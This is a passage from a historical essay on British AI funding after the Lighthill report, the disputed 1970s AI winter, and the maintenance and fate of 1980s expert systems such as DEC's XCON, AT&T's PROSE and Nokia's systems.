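The critics mainly objected to Lighthill's categories. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for "basic" research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not an animal or a factory uses them. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. It would be odd to judge that science by its equipment. John McCarthy of Stanford likewise argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's scheme had no place for what McCarthy considered the field's main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving independently of any application or any brain.

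This objection seems right, because Lighthill assumed that B was a bridge and then criticized it for failing to connect the other two categories. Michie was partly responsible for the image, though. In a report to the same council in the mid-1960s, he had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, the study of the nervous system at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie, directly or indirectly.

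Lighthill's critics said they already knew about the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognized the problem from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems. Sutherland considered the explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against category B, but replied that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would overcome it. That reply was fair on the evidence of 1973. The obstacle was long known, but its severity was still uncertain, and funders had no proof that it would make the research fail.

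McCarthy also objected to the landing system as an example. He argued that it worked because radio beams guided the aircraft to a straight, clear runway, and that landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would require AI, which was nowhere near ready. In making this defence, he conceded Lighthill's practical point, since airlines had runways and radio beams and did not need to land on dirt strips.

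The replies were divided. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities. He did mention one general principle that AI had found, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael showing that their guided search method is certain to find the shortest route to a goal if it never overestimates the remaining distance. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who himself worked at Edinburgh, praised Lighthill's critique of AI as technology and defended AI mainly as a way of testing theories of the human mind.

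Even Sutherland, who wrote the longest defence, thought that much British work was seven years behind the leading American laboratories and that Britain had too few first-class researchers to spend £1 million profitably straight away. He recommended sending young researchers to the United States, attracting some Americans to Britain, and supporting good individuals generously for five to seven years. Michie rejected this assessment, but it gave the council a reason for caution unrelated to theoretical limits.

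### What the council withdrew, and why

In the usual account, Britain then ended support for AI at most of its universities. An overview attached to the papers by Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and at the council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody tried to start another large effort until a meeting in September 1982, which led to the AI part of Alvey, a national computing programme.

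The amount withdrawn is harder to establish. Lighthill gave no costed recommendations, and the published version left out all his comments on particular British projects. The events at Edinburgh are clearer. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI flourish there by allowing the university to reorganize the work "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Lighthill was defending his own record, so his claim that AI flourished deserves some caution, but the letter suggests that the reorganization was partly about Michie.

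Haigh claims that the council commissioned the report to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory, and a fair amount of circumstantial evidence supports this. The council sought an opinion from outside the field even though, as Michie pointed out in his reply, a panel of its own computing specialists had already recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence. The sociologist James Fleck, in a passage Agar quotes, also wrote that the talent, publicity and concentration on research of Michie's group had attracted hostility from neighbouring departments with heavy teaching loads.

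However, the council published rebuttals by Michie and Sutherland alongside the report, which would be odd if its only aim was to justify a decision it had already made. Agar concludes from the archives only that the council steered Lighthill. A funder can have doubts about a laboratory, choose a reviewer likely to share them, and still want to know what he finds. There is good evidence that the council steered Lighthill, and Haigh's stronger claim is plausible but goes beyond that evidence.

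Agar's other explanation is that Lighthill believed the best research stays close to practical problems. That would explain his dislike of category B, but it fits less well with his treatment of Michie, who liked large projects with possible industrial uses and had helped launch a company to sell software from his department. Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about this, ignored it or set it aside.

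The best test of the theoretical explanation is to compare British funders with others who faced the same obstacle. A search with 10 choices at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences in any country. Michie estimated that the United States was supporting AI on at least twenty times the British scale, and Lighthill noted that Japan had just announced a £40 million programme to automate factory assembly. The Japanese programme is a weak counterexample because it was category A work, but the American laboratories were doing the same research Lighthill had condemned, and eleven of their researchers wrote to Flowers in May 1973 to protest.

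One reason for the difference, Lighthill wrote, was that scientists in countries where the military paid tended to hide their disagreements in the hope of increasing total funding, and a poorer country such as Britain could not afford that. The combinatorial explosion gave a council worried about costs a respectable reason to choose this field for cuts. It probably would not have persuaded a funder with more money and fewer doubts about the people involved.

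### Was there a general winter in the 1970s?

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes the view, found in many accounts, that the Lighthill report started an international AI winter lasting from 1974 to 1980. Haigh's evidence is mainly the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing researchers and professionals. SIGART had 1,241 members when the report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven ACM members. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

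Membership is a poor measure of funding. Joining an interest group costs little, and people do it for many reasons. SIGART's bulletin divided American AI into a few prominent sites with major efforts, many sites with a few researchers each, and scattered people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Growth in the last group would have raised membership without anyone winning a grant. If total funding had stayed flat from 1973 to 1978, the money per member would have fallen by nearly two thirds as membership grew. Haigh concedes that the prominent sites, which depended on DARPA, may have been suffering.

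His second measure has a similar weakness, since how often people write about AI evidently doesn't track spending on it. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books during the 1970s, but its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA was funding AI research generously.

However, the figures are good evidence about interest, and a winter requires both interest and funding to fall. SIGART's membership nearly tripled in five years, so interest was not falling. Haigh's conclusion therefore holds for AI as a whole, although funding could still have collapsed in particular places, including Britain. The growth also counts against theoretical limits as a general cause, because thousands of people joined SIGART even though anyone joining in 1976 could have read about XOR and the combinatorial explosion.

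### Barriers of representation, computation and statistics

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar have tried to state more carefully what theory can explain. They define a barrier to a method as a combination of three constraints:

- Representation: the method cannot express some of the answers it needs, as a single-layer perceptron cannot express XOR.
- Computation: finding the answer takes too long, as in search, or in the worst cases of training a network.
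- Statistics: the method needs more examples than anyone has before theory can guarantee that it will work on new cases. By the authors' rough calculation, a network with 10,000 weights would need about 32 million labelled examples for a useful guarantee, far more than anyone had in the 1980s.

A method is in a "winter regime" when at least two of the constraints apply at once, given the data and computing power of the day. The paper argues that these limits made the leading methods fragile, but that economics and institutions also mattered and no theorem caused a winter by itself. It also makes a stronger claim, which needs testing, that this fragility was necessary for the collapses associated with past winters.

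The paper's central proposition requires two constraints where one would be enough. It states that if any two apply, a learning system must have at least one of three problems: errors that no amount of training removes, training that is not feasible, or guarantees that are worthless. But each constraint already produces its own problem. The paper accurately describes the proposition as a reorganization of known results rather than a new theorem.

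A more serious difficulty is that the definition also fits today's neural networks. Training them is still intractable in the worst case, and the classical guarantees are still close to useless for deep networks unless their weights are tightly controlled, as the authors acknowledge. Two of the three constraints, read literally, therefore apply to the methods that now attract more investment than any others in the history of AI. The authors reply, in effect, that these constraints no longer hold back practical work. That is true, but it means that whether a method counts as fragile depends on its performance rather than on the theorems.

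Several of the theorems in their survey also came after the disappointments they are meant to explain. The analysis of why error signals fade in deep networks, for instance, dates from 1991 and 1994, when the winter they connect it with was already under way. A limit can affect results before anyone proves that it exists, so these theorems may still help explain why systems disappointed, but they cannot have been the funders' reasons for cutting support.

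Hand-written expert systems, which lost their funding in that same winter, fit the scheme badly. With enough rules, they could represent any decision that depends on a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. But thirty facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and experts could write rules for only a tiny fraction of them. This somewhat supports the view that brittleness was a capability limit, though the limit was on what people could write down rather than on what rules could express.

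The statistical constraint hardly applies to expert systems, because the central proposition covers only learning systems and most expert systems did not learn from examples.

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar make two arguments about computation. The first is that checking rules against a set of facts can take exponential time in the worst case, though they call this an illustration rather than a tight estimate. The second is that a program that reasons about actions may need a separate statement for every fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean 100,000 statements. But the total grows with the number of actions times the number of facts, not exponentially, and a program that diagnoses faults without planning actions avoids most of these statements.

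The paper's table of barriers does have a row for symbolic knowledge, which lists brittleness and a "combinatorial maintenance burden", but none of its theorems establishes that burden for expert systems in use. The framework also assumes a fixed family of tasks, so it leaves out maintenance failures, which happen because a company's products, prices and procedures keep changing.

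## XCON: maintaining an expert system that worked

XCON is the best case for studying what it takes to keep an expert system up to date, because it worked. DEC used it in manufacturing from January 1980 until at least 1989.

### The task

DEC let customers choose the parts of their computers, and in 1979 its VAX-11/780 had about 420 components on offer. A typical system used 90 or so, and most systems were one of a kind, as John McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981). About a fifth of the orders that reached the factory lacked a necessary part. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. DEC had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this job.

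McDermott (1980) shows in *R1* how the parts constrained one another. One kind of box had room for five small frames that held circuit boards. A large frame could usually replace two small ones, but not the second and third, because those two drew power from different regulators and all the boards in a frame had to share one. If the boards did not fit, someone had to decide whether to put them in a slightly worse order or add another box, which might need another cabinet.

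McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the 1984 panel), proposed a rule-based program in December 1978. DEC would not pay until it saw a prototype, so the university paid at first. DARPA had sponsored the research behind OPS, the programming language he used.

### How the program chose its next step

McDermott called the program R1, and DEC called it XCON. It kept its if-then rules in one store and descriptions of DEC's components in another. A third store, called working memory, held the facts about the current order and the partly finished configuration. The program repeated a three-step cycle:

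1. *Match.* It compared every rule's conditions with working memory and listed the rules whose conditions all held.
2. *Choose.* If several rules matched, it picked one. When one rule used all the facts that another used and at least one more, the more specific rule won.
3. *Fire.* It carried out the chosen rule's action, which usually changed working memory, and began again. It stopped when no rule matched or when a rule told it to.

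Stefik (1995), in a textbook on such systems, prints several of XCON's rules. One of them amounts to this:

- If the current task is assigning a power supply,
- and a cabinet already holds an adapter for peripheral devices, in a known position,
- and the cabinet has space for a power supply to serve that position,
- and a power supply is available,
- and no regulator of type H7101 is available,
- then add an H7101 regulator to the order.

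A second rule has the same conditions, except that a regulator *is* available, and it puts the power supply and the regulator in the cabinet. Once the first rule has fired, working memory contains a regulator, so the first rule no longer matches and the second does. Developers therefore did not have to specify the order of the two steps.

A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, or roughly 10⁴⁷⁷ routes in all. This combinatorial explosion is far larger than the one in chess. R1 avoided nearly all of the search because its rules usually held enough knowledge to pick a step it would never have to undo. At about 0.15 seconds a step, 1,000 steps took two and a half minutes, the average time for an order at the end of 1979. Lighthill had described this kind of success, which relies on a lot of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem.

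### Early errors, and who caught them

The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed from its mistakes on harder orders that it had half the knowledge it needed. He promised that by the end of September he would deliver a program that got at least 75% of orders right and was easy to correct when it got one wrong. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then R1 had 750 rules, because special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task.

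That autumn DEC tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. A team of six experts spent eight hours reviewing the first configuration, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten involved details finer than the human configurers normally worked out. The experts recommended putting R1 into use.

At the first factory to use R1, the technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became its supervisor and checked its diagrams before technicians used them to build anything. From May to December 1980, supervisors filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell about evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the data typed in, and false alarms. The first three groups, about three fifths of the reports, were faults in R1's own rules and data, which implies a fault in R1 affected roughly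 24% of orders.

Many people at DEC were disturbed because they had expected R1 to get at least 90% right. They should have expected this from the test, in which R1 made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, also a rate of 24%.

DEC kept paying for R1 anyway. DEC already paid technical editors to do work similar to the supervisor's check, so R1's errors added less to costs than a machine translation's errors did. Configuration errors are also easier to notice than bad translations, because a technician can't install a board that doesn't fit. Errors that got as far as assembly could still cause expensive delays.

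By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon*. The method had not changed, so the early errors were reliability failures rather than a capability limit. In 1981 McDermott had worried that DEC's staff did not realize that the program "will always make mistakes", but they evidently came to accept this.

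### From 250 rules to thousands

Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, thought that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system (*R1 And Beyond*, 1984). By 1984 XCON had 2,500 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that it had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year.

| Date | Rules | What the figure covers | Source |
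|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for the VAX-11/780 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that DEC tested | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | VAX-11/780 and 11/750 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | XCON when DEC's staff took over its upkeep | Polit |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States, and some other machines | Polit |
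| 1987 | 6,200 | XCON | Soloway and colleagues |
| 1989 | 17,500 | Probably XCON and related systems | Stefik |

Stefik attributes the 1989 figure to XCON alone, but his source, Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), covers a group of configuration systems. If the figure were for XCON alone, the program would have nearly tripled in two years.

Much of the early growth in XCON's rule base came from DEC wanting the program to do more. XCON gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980. Only about 100 of them filled gaps that problem reports had exposed, and the other 250 gave it new abilities. For example, it could now configure incomplete orders without adding the missing parts, because factory staff preferred to ask the customer first. It could also plan where cabinets should stand in the customer's room.

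### Twelve changes every working day

If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, that is 3,100 rules, or about 12 a day over 250 working days. The number of changes would be higher if some rules changed more than once.

In principle, each change could affect any other rule. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so as XCON grew 25-fold, from 250 rules in the prototype to 6,200 in 1987, the number of pairs grew more than 600-fold, from about 31,000 to about 19.2 million.

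Most of those pairs could never interact. A rule usually belonged to one subtask, such as assigning a power supply, and matched only while the program was working on that subtask. Stefik puts the number of subtasks at several hundred. If there were 300 with equal numbers of rules, only about 61,000 pairs would belong to the same subtask. The 19 million is therefore an upper limit on the pairs that could interact, and the hard part for a maintainer was finding the few distant rules that did.

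XCON's designers tried to keep such interactions rare by dividing the work into six stages. The program checked the order, filled the cabinets around the processor, filled the cabinets for peripheral devices, added panels, planned the floor layout and assigned the cables. Cables came last because their length depends on where the cabinets stand. Some early decisions still affected later ones, so XCON also had to look ahead for conflicts before making a decision. Stefik blames these look-ahead checks for making the rule base so hard to maintain.

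Even rules within a single subtask could interfere with each other. Suppose DEC introduces a cabinet with a built-in regulator. A programmer copies the regulator rule above, adds the condition that the cabinet is the new model, and changes the action to installing only the power supply. The new rule uses one more fact than the old one, so the program picks it whenever both match. The program now treats the new cabinet correctly without any change to the old rule.

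But if the order includes a spare regulator, the new rule does not match, because it still requires that no regulator is available. The companion rule fires instead and installs a regulator that the cabinet doesn't need. Any later rule that calculates power or space from the cabinet's contents will then start from a wrong figure. The programmer could have prevented this by adding a second new rule, but only if they knew the companion rule existed.

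The rule base mixed facts about DEC's products with instructions about what the program should do next. Skovgaard (1996) argued that such instructions make a rule base very hard to maintain because they have no basis in the problem itself. Skovgaard was promoting a rival configurator, but the criticism fits XCON's look-ahead checks.

### RIME

DEC had already seen that a rewrite could help. In 1980 four people at Carnegie Mellon spent about four person-months rewriting R1 in a newer version of OPS. They cut it from 750 rules to 500, even though the new version could do slightly more. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted rule base, and he expected R1 to need rewriting again.

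For the next large rewrite, DEC developed RIME, which Soloway and colleagues call a new rule-based language and Stefik calls a programming methodology. In the old XCON, the knowledge needed for one decision, such as where in a cabinet to put a part, was spread over many rules and sometimes duplicated. RIME required programmers to give each such decision its own name and place in the program. It also split each decision into steps, in which some rules proposed options, others eliminated the worse ones, and the program then selected an option and carried it out.

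In the cabinet example, one rule would propose installing the power supply alone and another would propose adding a regulator. A third would rule out adding a regulator if the cabinet already had one. A programmer could find all three under the same decision, and the program compared the options before changing the configuration. This structure also let maintainers specialize, which mattered because no one person could keep track of all DEC's products.

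RIME could make each change easier but could not reduce the number of changes that DEC's new products required. Stefik reports that in 1989 about 40% of the rule base was still changing each year. If that applied to all 17,500 rules, 7,000 rules would change each year, or 28 each working day.

The Middlesex notes say that expensive rewriting was needed to restore XCON's operation, which implies that the program had broken down. Soloway and colleagues described its performance in 1987 as satisfactory and said that it was becoming harder to change. Their account is better because they were writing at the time and about the rewrite itself. DEC paid for the rewrite so that it could keep changing a program that still worked.

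### AT&T's alternative

AT&T faced a similar problem with telephone equipment. One product, a switching system for digital lines, had perhaps 100,000 or more possible configurations and could cost over $1 million. Preparing a correct order by hand took one to two weeks. The immediate reason AT&T built a configurator, called PROSE, was that its drawings, ordering guides and spreadsheets kept becoming inconsistent with one another. But PROSE's developers had also studied R1's problems and designed PROSE to avoid them, as Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993).

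PROSE kept its product knowledge as descriptions of what was allowed, separate from the code that searched for a configuration. For example, one type of shelf had seven slots, shared by two kinds of circuit pack. A rule limited packs of the first kind to seven minus the number of the second. If an engineer chose two of the second kind, PROSE calculated that at most five of the first would fit. It also used the rule to reject a customer's list that had two of the second kind and six of the first. The same rule served for both tasks and did not specify which step came first.

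The software also checked the descriptions against one another and flagged many inconsistencies when a developer loaded the knowledge base, before anyone used it for an order. XCON's maintainers had relied on problem reports from factories to find many similar mistakes.

Seven people delivered the first release of PROSE in eight months, though they used an existing language. When AT&T later made sweeping changes to the switching system, the developers edited only the knowledge base, which also updated the pricing, engineering and customer service programs that shared it. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, at 40–50% a year. So although the products determined how much had to change, the difficulty of each change depended largely on how the program stored its knowledge.

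This evidence is limited because PROSE's developers were describing their own system, and they listed lower operating costs as an expected benefit without measuring them. PROSE was also only three years old, an age at which XCON had been fairly easy to extend. But other developers moved in the same direction. In *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues place rule-based configurators before model-based ones, which describe the product separately from the problem solving.

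### Whether XCON paid for its upkeep

DEC's first support group for XCON, set up in 1980, had 12 people: a manager, five who maintained and extended the program, three who collected data on components, and three who worked on how DEC's departments used it. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain XCON itself. When a second program arrived from the university, XSEL, which helped sales staff choose parts, XCON's maintainers had no time for it, so DEC had to train others. Polit describes the resulting training scheme as 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. DEC therefore paid new maintainers for about a year before they worked independently.

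The usual estimate of XCON's savings in the mid-to-late 1980s is $25 million a year. The Middlesex notes and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* both give this figure. Haigh reports more than $40 million for XCON and a related system combined, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

As a rough calculation, suppose that by 1989 DEC had 60 technical staff on its configuration systems, five times the original group, and that each cost a generous $150,000 a year including computers and overheads. Upkeep would then have cost $9 million a year, less than a quarter of the $40 million savings. DEC could have employed about 270 such people before upkeep used up the savings.

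DEC had a reason to estimate the savings generously, because it sold computers for AI work and XCON had given it a reputation as a leader in the field. But even if the true savings were half as large, they would still be more than twice the assumed cost.

When and why DEC stopped using XCON is poorly documented. Maintenance may have contributed, but so may the decline of DEC's business in the 1990s and Compaq's purchase of the company in 1998. XCON configured DEC's computers, so it would have had no use once DEC stopped selling them, however cheap it was to maintain. Its disappearance is therefore not evidence that it cost too much to maintain.

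The available evidence suggests that XCON was profitable throughout the 1980s. DEC was able and willing to pay for its upkeep, and even funded a replacement language to make that easier, so XCON was not a maintenance failure.

A smaller company might have lost money on the same program. The savings grew with the number of orders, but the cost of upkeep depended mainly on how many products the rules covered and how often they changed. Based on the figures above, a company with DEC's range of products but fewer than about 23% as many orders would have spent more on upkeep than it saved. It could not have saved money by updating the rules less often, because a configurator that leaves out new products soon stops being useful.

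Few companies with so few orders would have had so many products, and most expert systems were much smaller than XCON. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections, notes that only a few had thousands of rules. So XCON shows that a rule base of that size needed a large business to pay for it, but not that every expert system needed one. PROSE suggests that a better design could have lowered the cost, although AT&T was also a very large company selling expensive equipment.

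According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology, so its costs and savings mattered outside DEC. To tell whether to expect similar savings, a buyer would have needed to know how many orders DEC processed and how many people DEC employed to keep the rules up to date.

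## What became of other companies' expert systems

Many expert systems of the early and mid-1980s did not last nearly as long as XCON. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used the telephone to track down an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications and collected detailed information on each. Most of these fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

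Gill found that missed technical or economic targets did not explain the losses. Four managerial problems mattered more:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The handover from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organization's priorities changed.

If that finding is right, most of these systems worked well enough and saved enough money, but their owners stopped using them anyway. It is the best direct evidence against blaming the technology, so it matters how reliable it is.

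### Which systems Gill could find

A system had to be fairly successful to appear in the catalogue. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes Gill's sample as systems that people had initially reported as successes, so projects whose rules never worked would mostly have been missing. The survey therefore shows that technical failure was seldom the main reason for giving up a system that had once seemed to work, but not that technical failure was rare among expert systems in general.

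Some of the best systems were probably missing too. In the late 1980s, two British consultants, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, visited companies that they expected to have interesting experience of the technology. They report in *Expert systems in UK business* that companies disclosed less about a project the closer it came to giving them a competitive advantage. A catalogue of publicized systems would tend to omit such projects, which might make the survival rate look too low. But abandoned systems are harder to trace by telephone, because the people who built them have often left. If Gill had failed to trace a quarter of the systems he looked for, and all of those were dead, the true survival rate would have been a quarter instead of a third.

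A fall to one third in five years means losing about a fifth of the remaining systems each year, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. Whether that is unusually high depends on how long other business software lasted. Companies also discard conventional programs when staff leave or the business changes, so some of these losses would have happened whatever method the programmers used.

The answers also came from people involved in the projects. Someone who spent two years building a system has a reason to blame management for its end, and a manager who cancelled one may find it easier to cite new priorities than the program's bad advice. Both biases would make technical faults look less important than they were.

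### Maintenance under another name

Two of Gill's four causes, the loss of developers and the poor handover, look a lot like maintenance failures. Suppose an insurer has a program that recommends premiums, and the developer who wrote its rules leaves in 1989. The program still gives good answers. In 1990 the insurer changes its policies, but nobody else understands the rules well enough to update them, and by 1991 the underwriters have stopped using the program. A survey could accurately record that the program met its technical target, saved money, and lost its developer. But it went out of use because the insurer would not pay someone to learn the rules and keep them correct.

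This was probably common, because many systems depended on very few people. Nurminen and colleagues summarize a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and developed by one person. Replacing that person was expensive. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages, and that companies that had bought software to automate expertise found they had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, a team few companies could have afforded.

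Nurminen and colleagues also summarize a study by Millett and Powell of a single anonymous company. The study lists insufficient resources for maintenance among the main causes of failure, along with poor project control and financial constraints. Gill's categories could conceal this sort of failure by managers to pay for maintenance.

The British survey is the main evidence on the other side. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins call maintaining expert systems a serious responsibility, but "far less onerous" than maintaining large programs in COBOL, the main language of business computing. However, the typical British system had taken one person between three months and two years to build, and a program that small would be easier to maintain than a large one anyway. The consultants also admit that companies talked most freely about their simplest applications.

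These studies suggest that the upkeep of a typical system was affordable but that companies often failed to provide for it. Better rules would not have helped a firm that budgeted for a project and then disbanded the team. This is still a maintenance failure, though, so Gill's finding is weaker evidence against technical explanations than it first appears. It counts against the idea that the systems gave bad answers when new, but is much less informative about whether they were hard to keep correct.

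### Good advice that people did not use

Users' rejection of a system also does not always mean the system was unreliable. They may reject it because they have seen it make mistakes, which would be a reliability failure, or because they dislike how it changes their work.

*Expert Systems Usage* (Gill, 1996) tested whether the long-term use of systems built in the early and mid-1980s was related to how they had changed their users' jobs. Research on job design predicts that people will keep using a tool that gives them more control over a task or makes it less routine, and the results agreed with those predictions. An accurate program could therefore fall out of use because it reduced a skilled judgement to typing answers to a computer's questions. This explanation can overlap with unreliability, because having to check everything an error-prone program produces also makes a job duller.

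MYCIN, a Stanford research program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, is the clearest case of good advice going unused. In a test published in 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them which treatments came from the program. The specialists rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65% of the time, and those of five Stanford faculty members between 42.5% and 62.5%.

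MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, so no hospital withdrew it because of its errors. A consultation could take half an hour of typing, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient. More accurate rules would not have removed either obstacle. The test of MYCIN covered only ten cases of one disease, so it provides little evidence of how the program would have handled patients with other illnesses.

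Speed could matter as much as accuracy. The oil services company Schlumberger built the Dipmeter Advisor to help interpret measurements from oil wells. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik report in *Expert Systems* (1986) that the first version was too slow and unwieldy, and remark that a system that slows experts down has only negative value. Schlumberger finished a new version in 1983, three years after the first was ready for testing.

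In 1983 the US Navy aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson went on its first cruise with ZOG, a menu-based information system from Carnegie Mellon, running on 28 networked computers. An expert system called AIRPLAN, built as an extension of ZOG, supported the launch and recovery of aircraft. Van Matre, Moy and McCann (1984), in *The ZOG Technology Demonstration Project*, evaluated the installation for the Navy. ZOG's users, mostly heads of departments and divisions, liked it and used it more as the cruise went on. But heat, vibration, power fluctuations and unstable software caused many failures, and repairs took more of the technicians' time than planned. The evaluators judged the hardware too unreliable for sustained use at sea, but recommended moving ZOG to the next stage of development immediately.

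That was a reliability failure, but it came from the computers and their software in general rather than from AIRPLAN's expertise. In a 1991 case study of AI on a Navy carrier, probably this one, Stephen Sloane called the attempt a failure for other reasons, which are close to Gill's. The crew's role in developing the software conflicted with the routines of an operating ship, and experienced officers thought the technology didn't suit their work. The difference between the two verdicts also suggests that enthusiasm during a first trial is a poor guide to whether people will still use a system years later.

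### Eight systems at Nokia

Surveys like Gill's cover many systems in little detail. Nurminen and colleagues instead closely followed eight systems that Nokia's research centre had developed from 1986 to 1990.

| System | Task | Outcome by 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| NICAD | Designing boiler plants | Still sold, by a separate company |
| RFT | Designing radio circuits | Only the graphical interface still in use |
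| Nokia Planner | Planning projects | Sold by a separate company from 1992; possibly still in use |
| CabCon | Designing cables | Trial use ended in 1996 |
| DXCON | Configuring telephone exchanges | Use ended in about 1997 |
| DMG | Diagnosing faults in radio links | Use ended in about 1992 |
| DXLib | Finding technical documents | Still supplied with Nokia's equipment |
| MATIAS | Assessing farm loans | Possibly still in use at a Finnish bank |

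DXCON fits Gill's account well. Nokia used it to configure several hundred deliveries, although some operations took about half an hour. The company stopped using it when the market for fixed telephone exchanges became less important to its business, and would have done so even if DXCON had been faster or more accurate.

CabCon does not fit this pattern. Customers needed such a wide range of cables that its rules could not generate good enough designs. It also had no graphical interface, so correcting a design by hand was clumsy. Either fault might have been tolerable alone, but together they made CabCon unattractive in the same way as machine translation in the 1960s, whose poor output was also expensive to correct.

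RFT's developers wanted to collect design rules from experienced engineers so that beginners could use them. A prototype was fairly easy to build, but keeping the rules up to date became a problem. Automatic design was also too inflexible, because engineers change their goals and constraints as a design develops. Only the graphical interface for drawing circuits lasted, and Nokia rewrote it for ordinary personal computers. Nokia Planner changed in a similar way, since its users mostly ignored automatic scheduling and moved tasks around themselves.

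Someone surveying Nokia by telephone could have counted RFT as a survivor, even though engineers had stopped relying on its rules. Some of the third of systems that were thriving in Gill's survey may similarly have been useful software that retained little of the original expert system.

MATIAS is evidence that an expert system could stay in use despite being hard to maintain. Its few thousand rules were hard to check and update, yet the bank kept it in production for years. Most of its knowledge came from written loan regulations, so the developers relied less on experts' memories. The bank also had to keep track of these complicated farm loan regulations with or without a computer.

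The eight systems show that one company could lose expert systems for different reasons, some managerial and some technical. They can't show how often expert systems failed, because the Nokia researchers had helped build all eight and chose them for having lasted.

### Rules that did not include their own limits

The main alternative to Gill's explanation is that hand-written rules were a limited method, and that users and managers were reacting to those limits even when they gave other reasons. The usual example of such a limit is brittleness.

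Suppose a program for diagnosing cars has a rule that if the engine turns over but won't start, and there is fuel in the tank, the owner should replace the spark plugs. The owner of a diesel car describes these symptoms, and the program recommends new spark plugs, which diesel engines don't have. A mechanic wouldn't make this mistake, because mechanics know what spark plugs are for. The program contains only a link between symptoms and a repair, so it can't detect that the link doesn't apply.

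Most expert systems of the 1980s worked like this. Bobrow and colleagues observe that such systems often contained no information about the limits of their knowledge. They call MYCIN "shallow" because its chains of reasoning were short and it had no model of the body, of how diseases cause symptoms, or of how treatments work.

Researchers knew of a deeper approach, which was to reason from general principles about how a device works. Sophie, a program for diagnosing faults, used such principles to predict what a device should do, compare that with what it actually did, and work out which part might have broken. But such programs worked in very small steps, and on the computers of 1986 they were usually too slow for large practical problems. A company could therefore either buy a faster program that gave no warning when a problem was beyond its knowledge, or wait for more research on the slower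 kind.

There is some direct evidence that expert systems lost sales because they were brittle. In a comment on Software Memories, a former employee of Smarts, which sold software for diagnosing faults in computer networks, recalls competing with expert systems in the mid-1990s. The best could handle only a couple of network changes per second, far too few for a real network, and they gave "completely absurd answers" to problems slightly beyond their rules. Smarts used a different method and, by this account, won easily. A competitor's former employee is not a neutral source, but the comparison is useful because both products attempted the same task for the same kind of customer, and the difference in method seems to have mattered.

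### Getting knowledge out of experts

Making the rules cover more cases ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slowness and cost of getting experts' knowledge into rules by hand. A specialist called a knowledge engineer usually did the work, in steps that Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM:

1. Interview an expert about how they make decisions.
2. Write candidate rules from the answers.
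3. Run the rules on test cases and look for mistakes.
4. Trace the chain of rules behind each mistake.
5. Ask the expert what should change, and test again.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions. That may be true for a narrow task. But every round of corrections took up more of the expert's time, and companies wanted these programs because their experts had so little of it.

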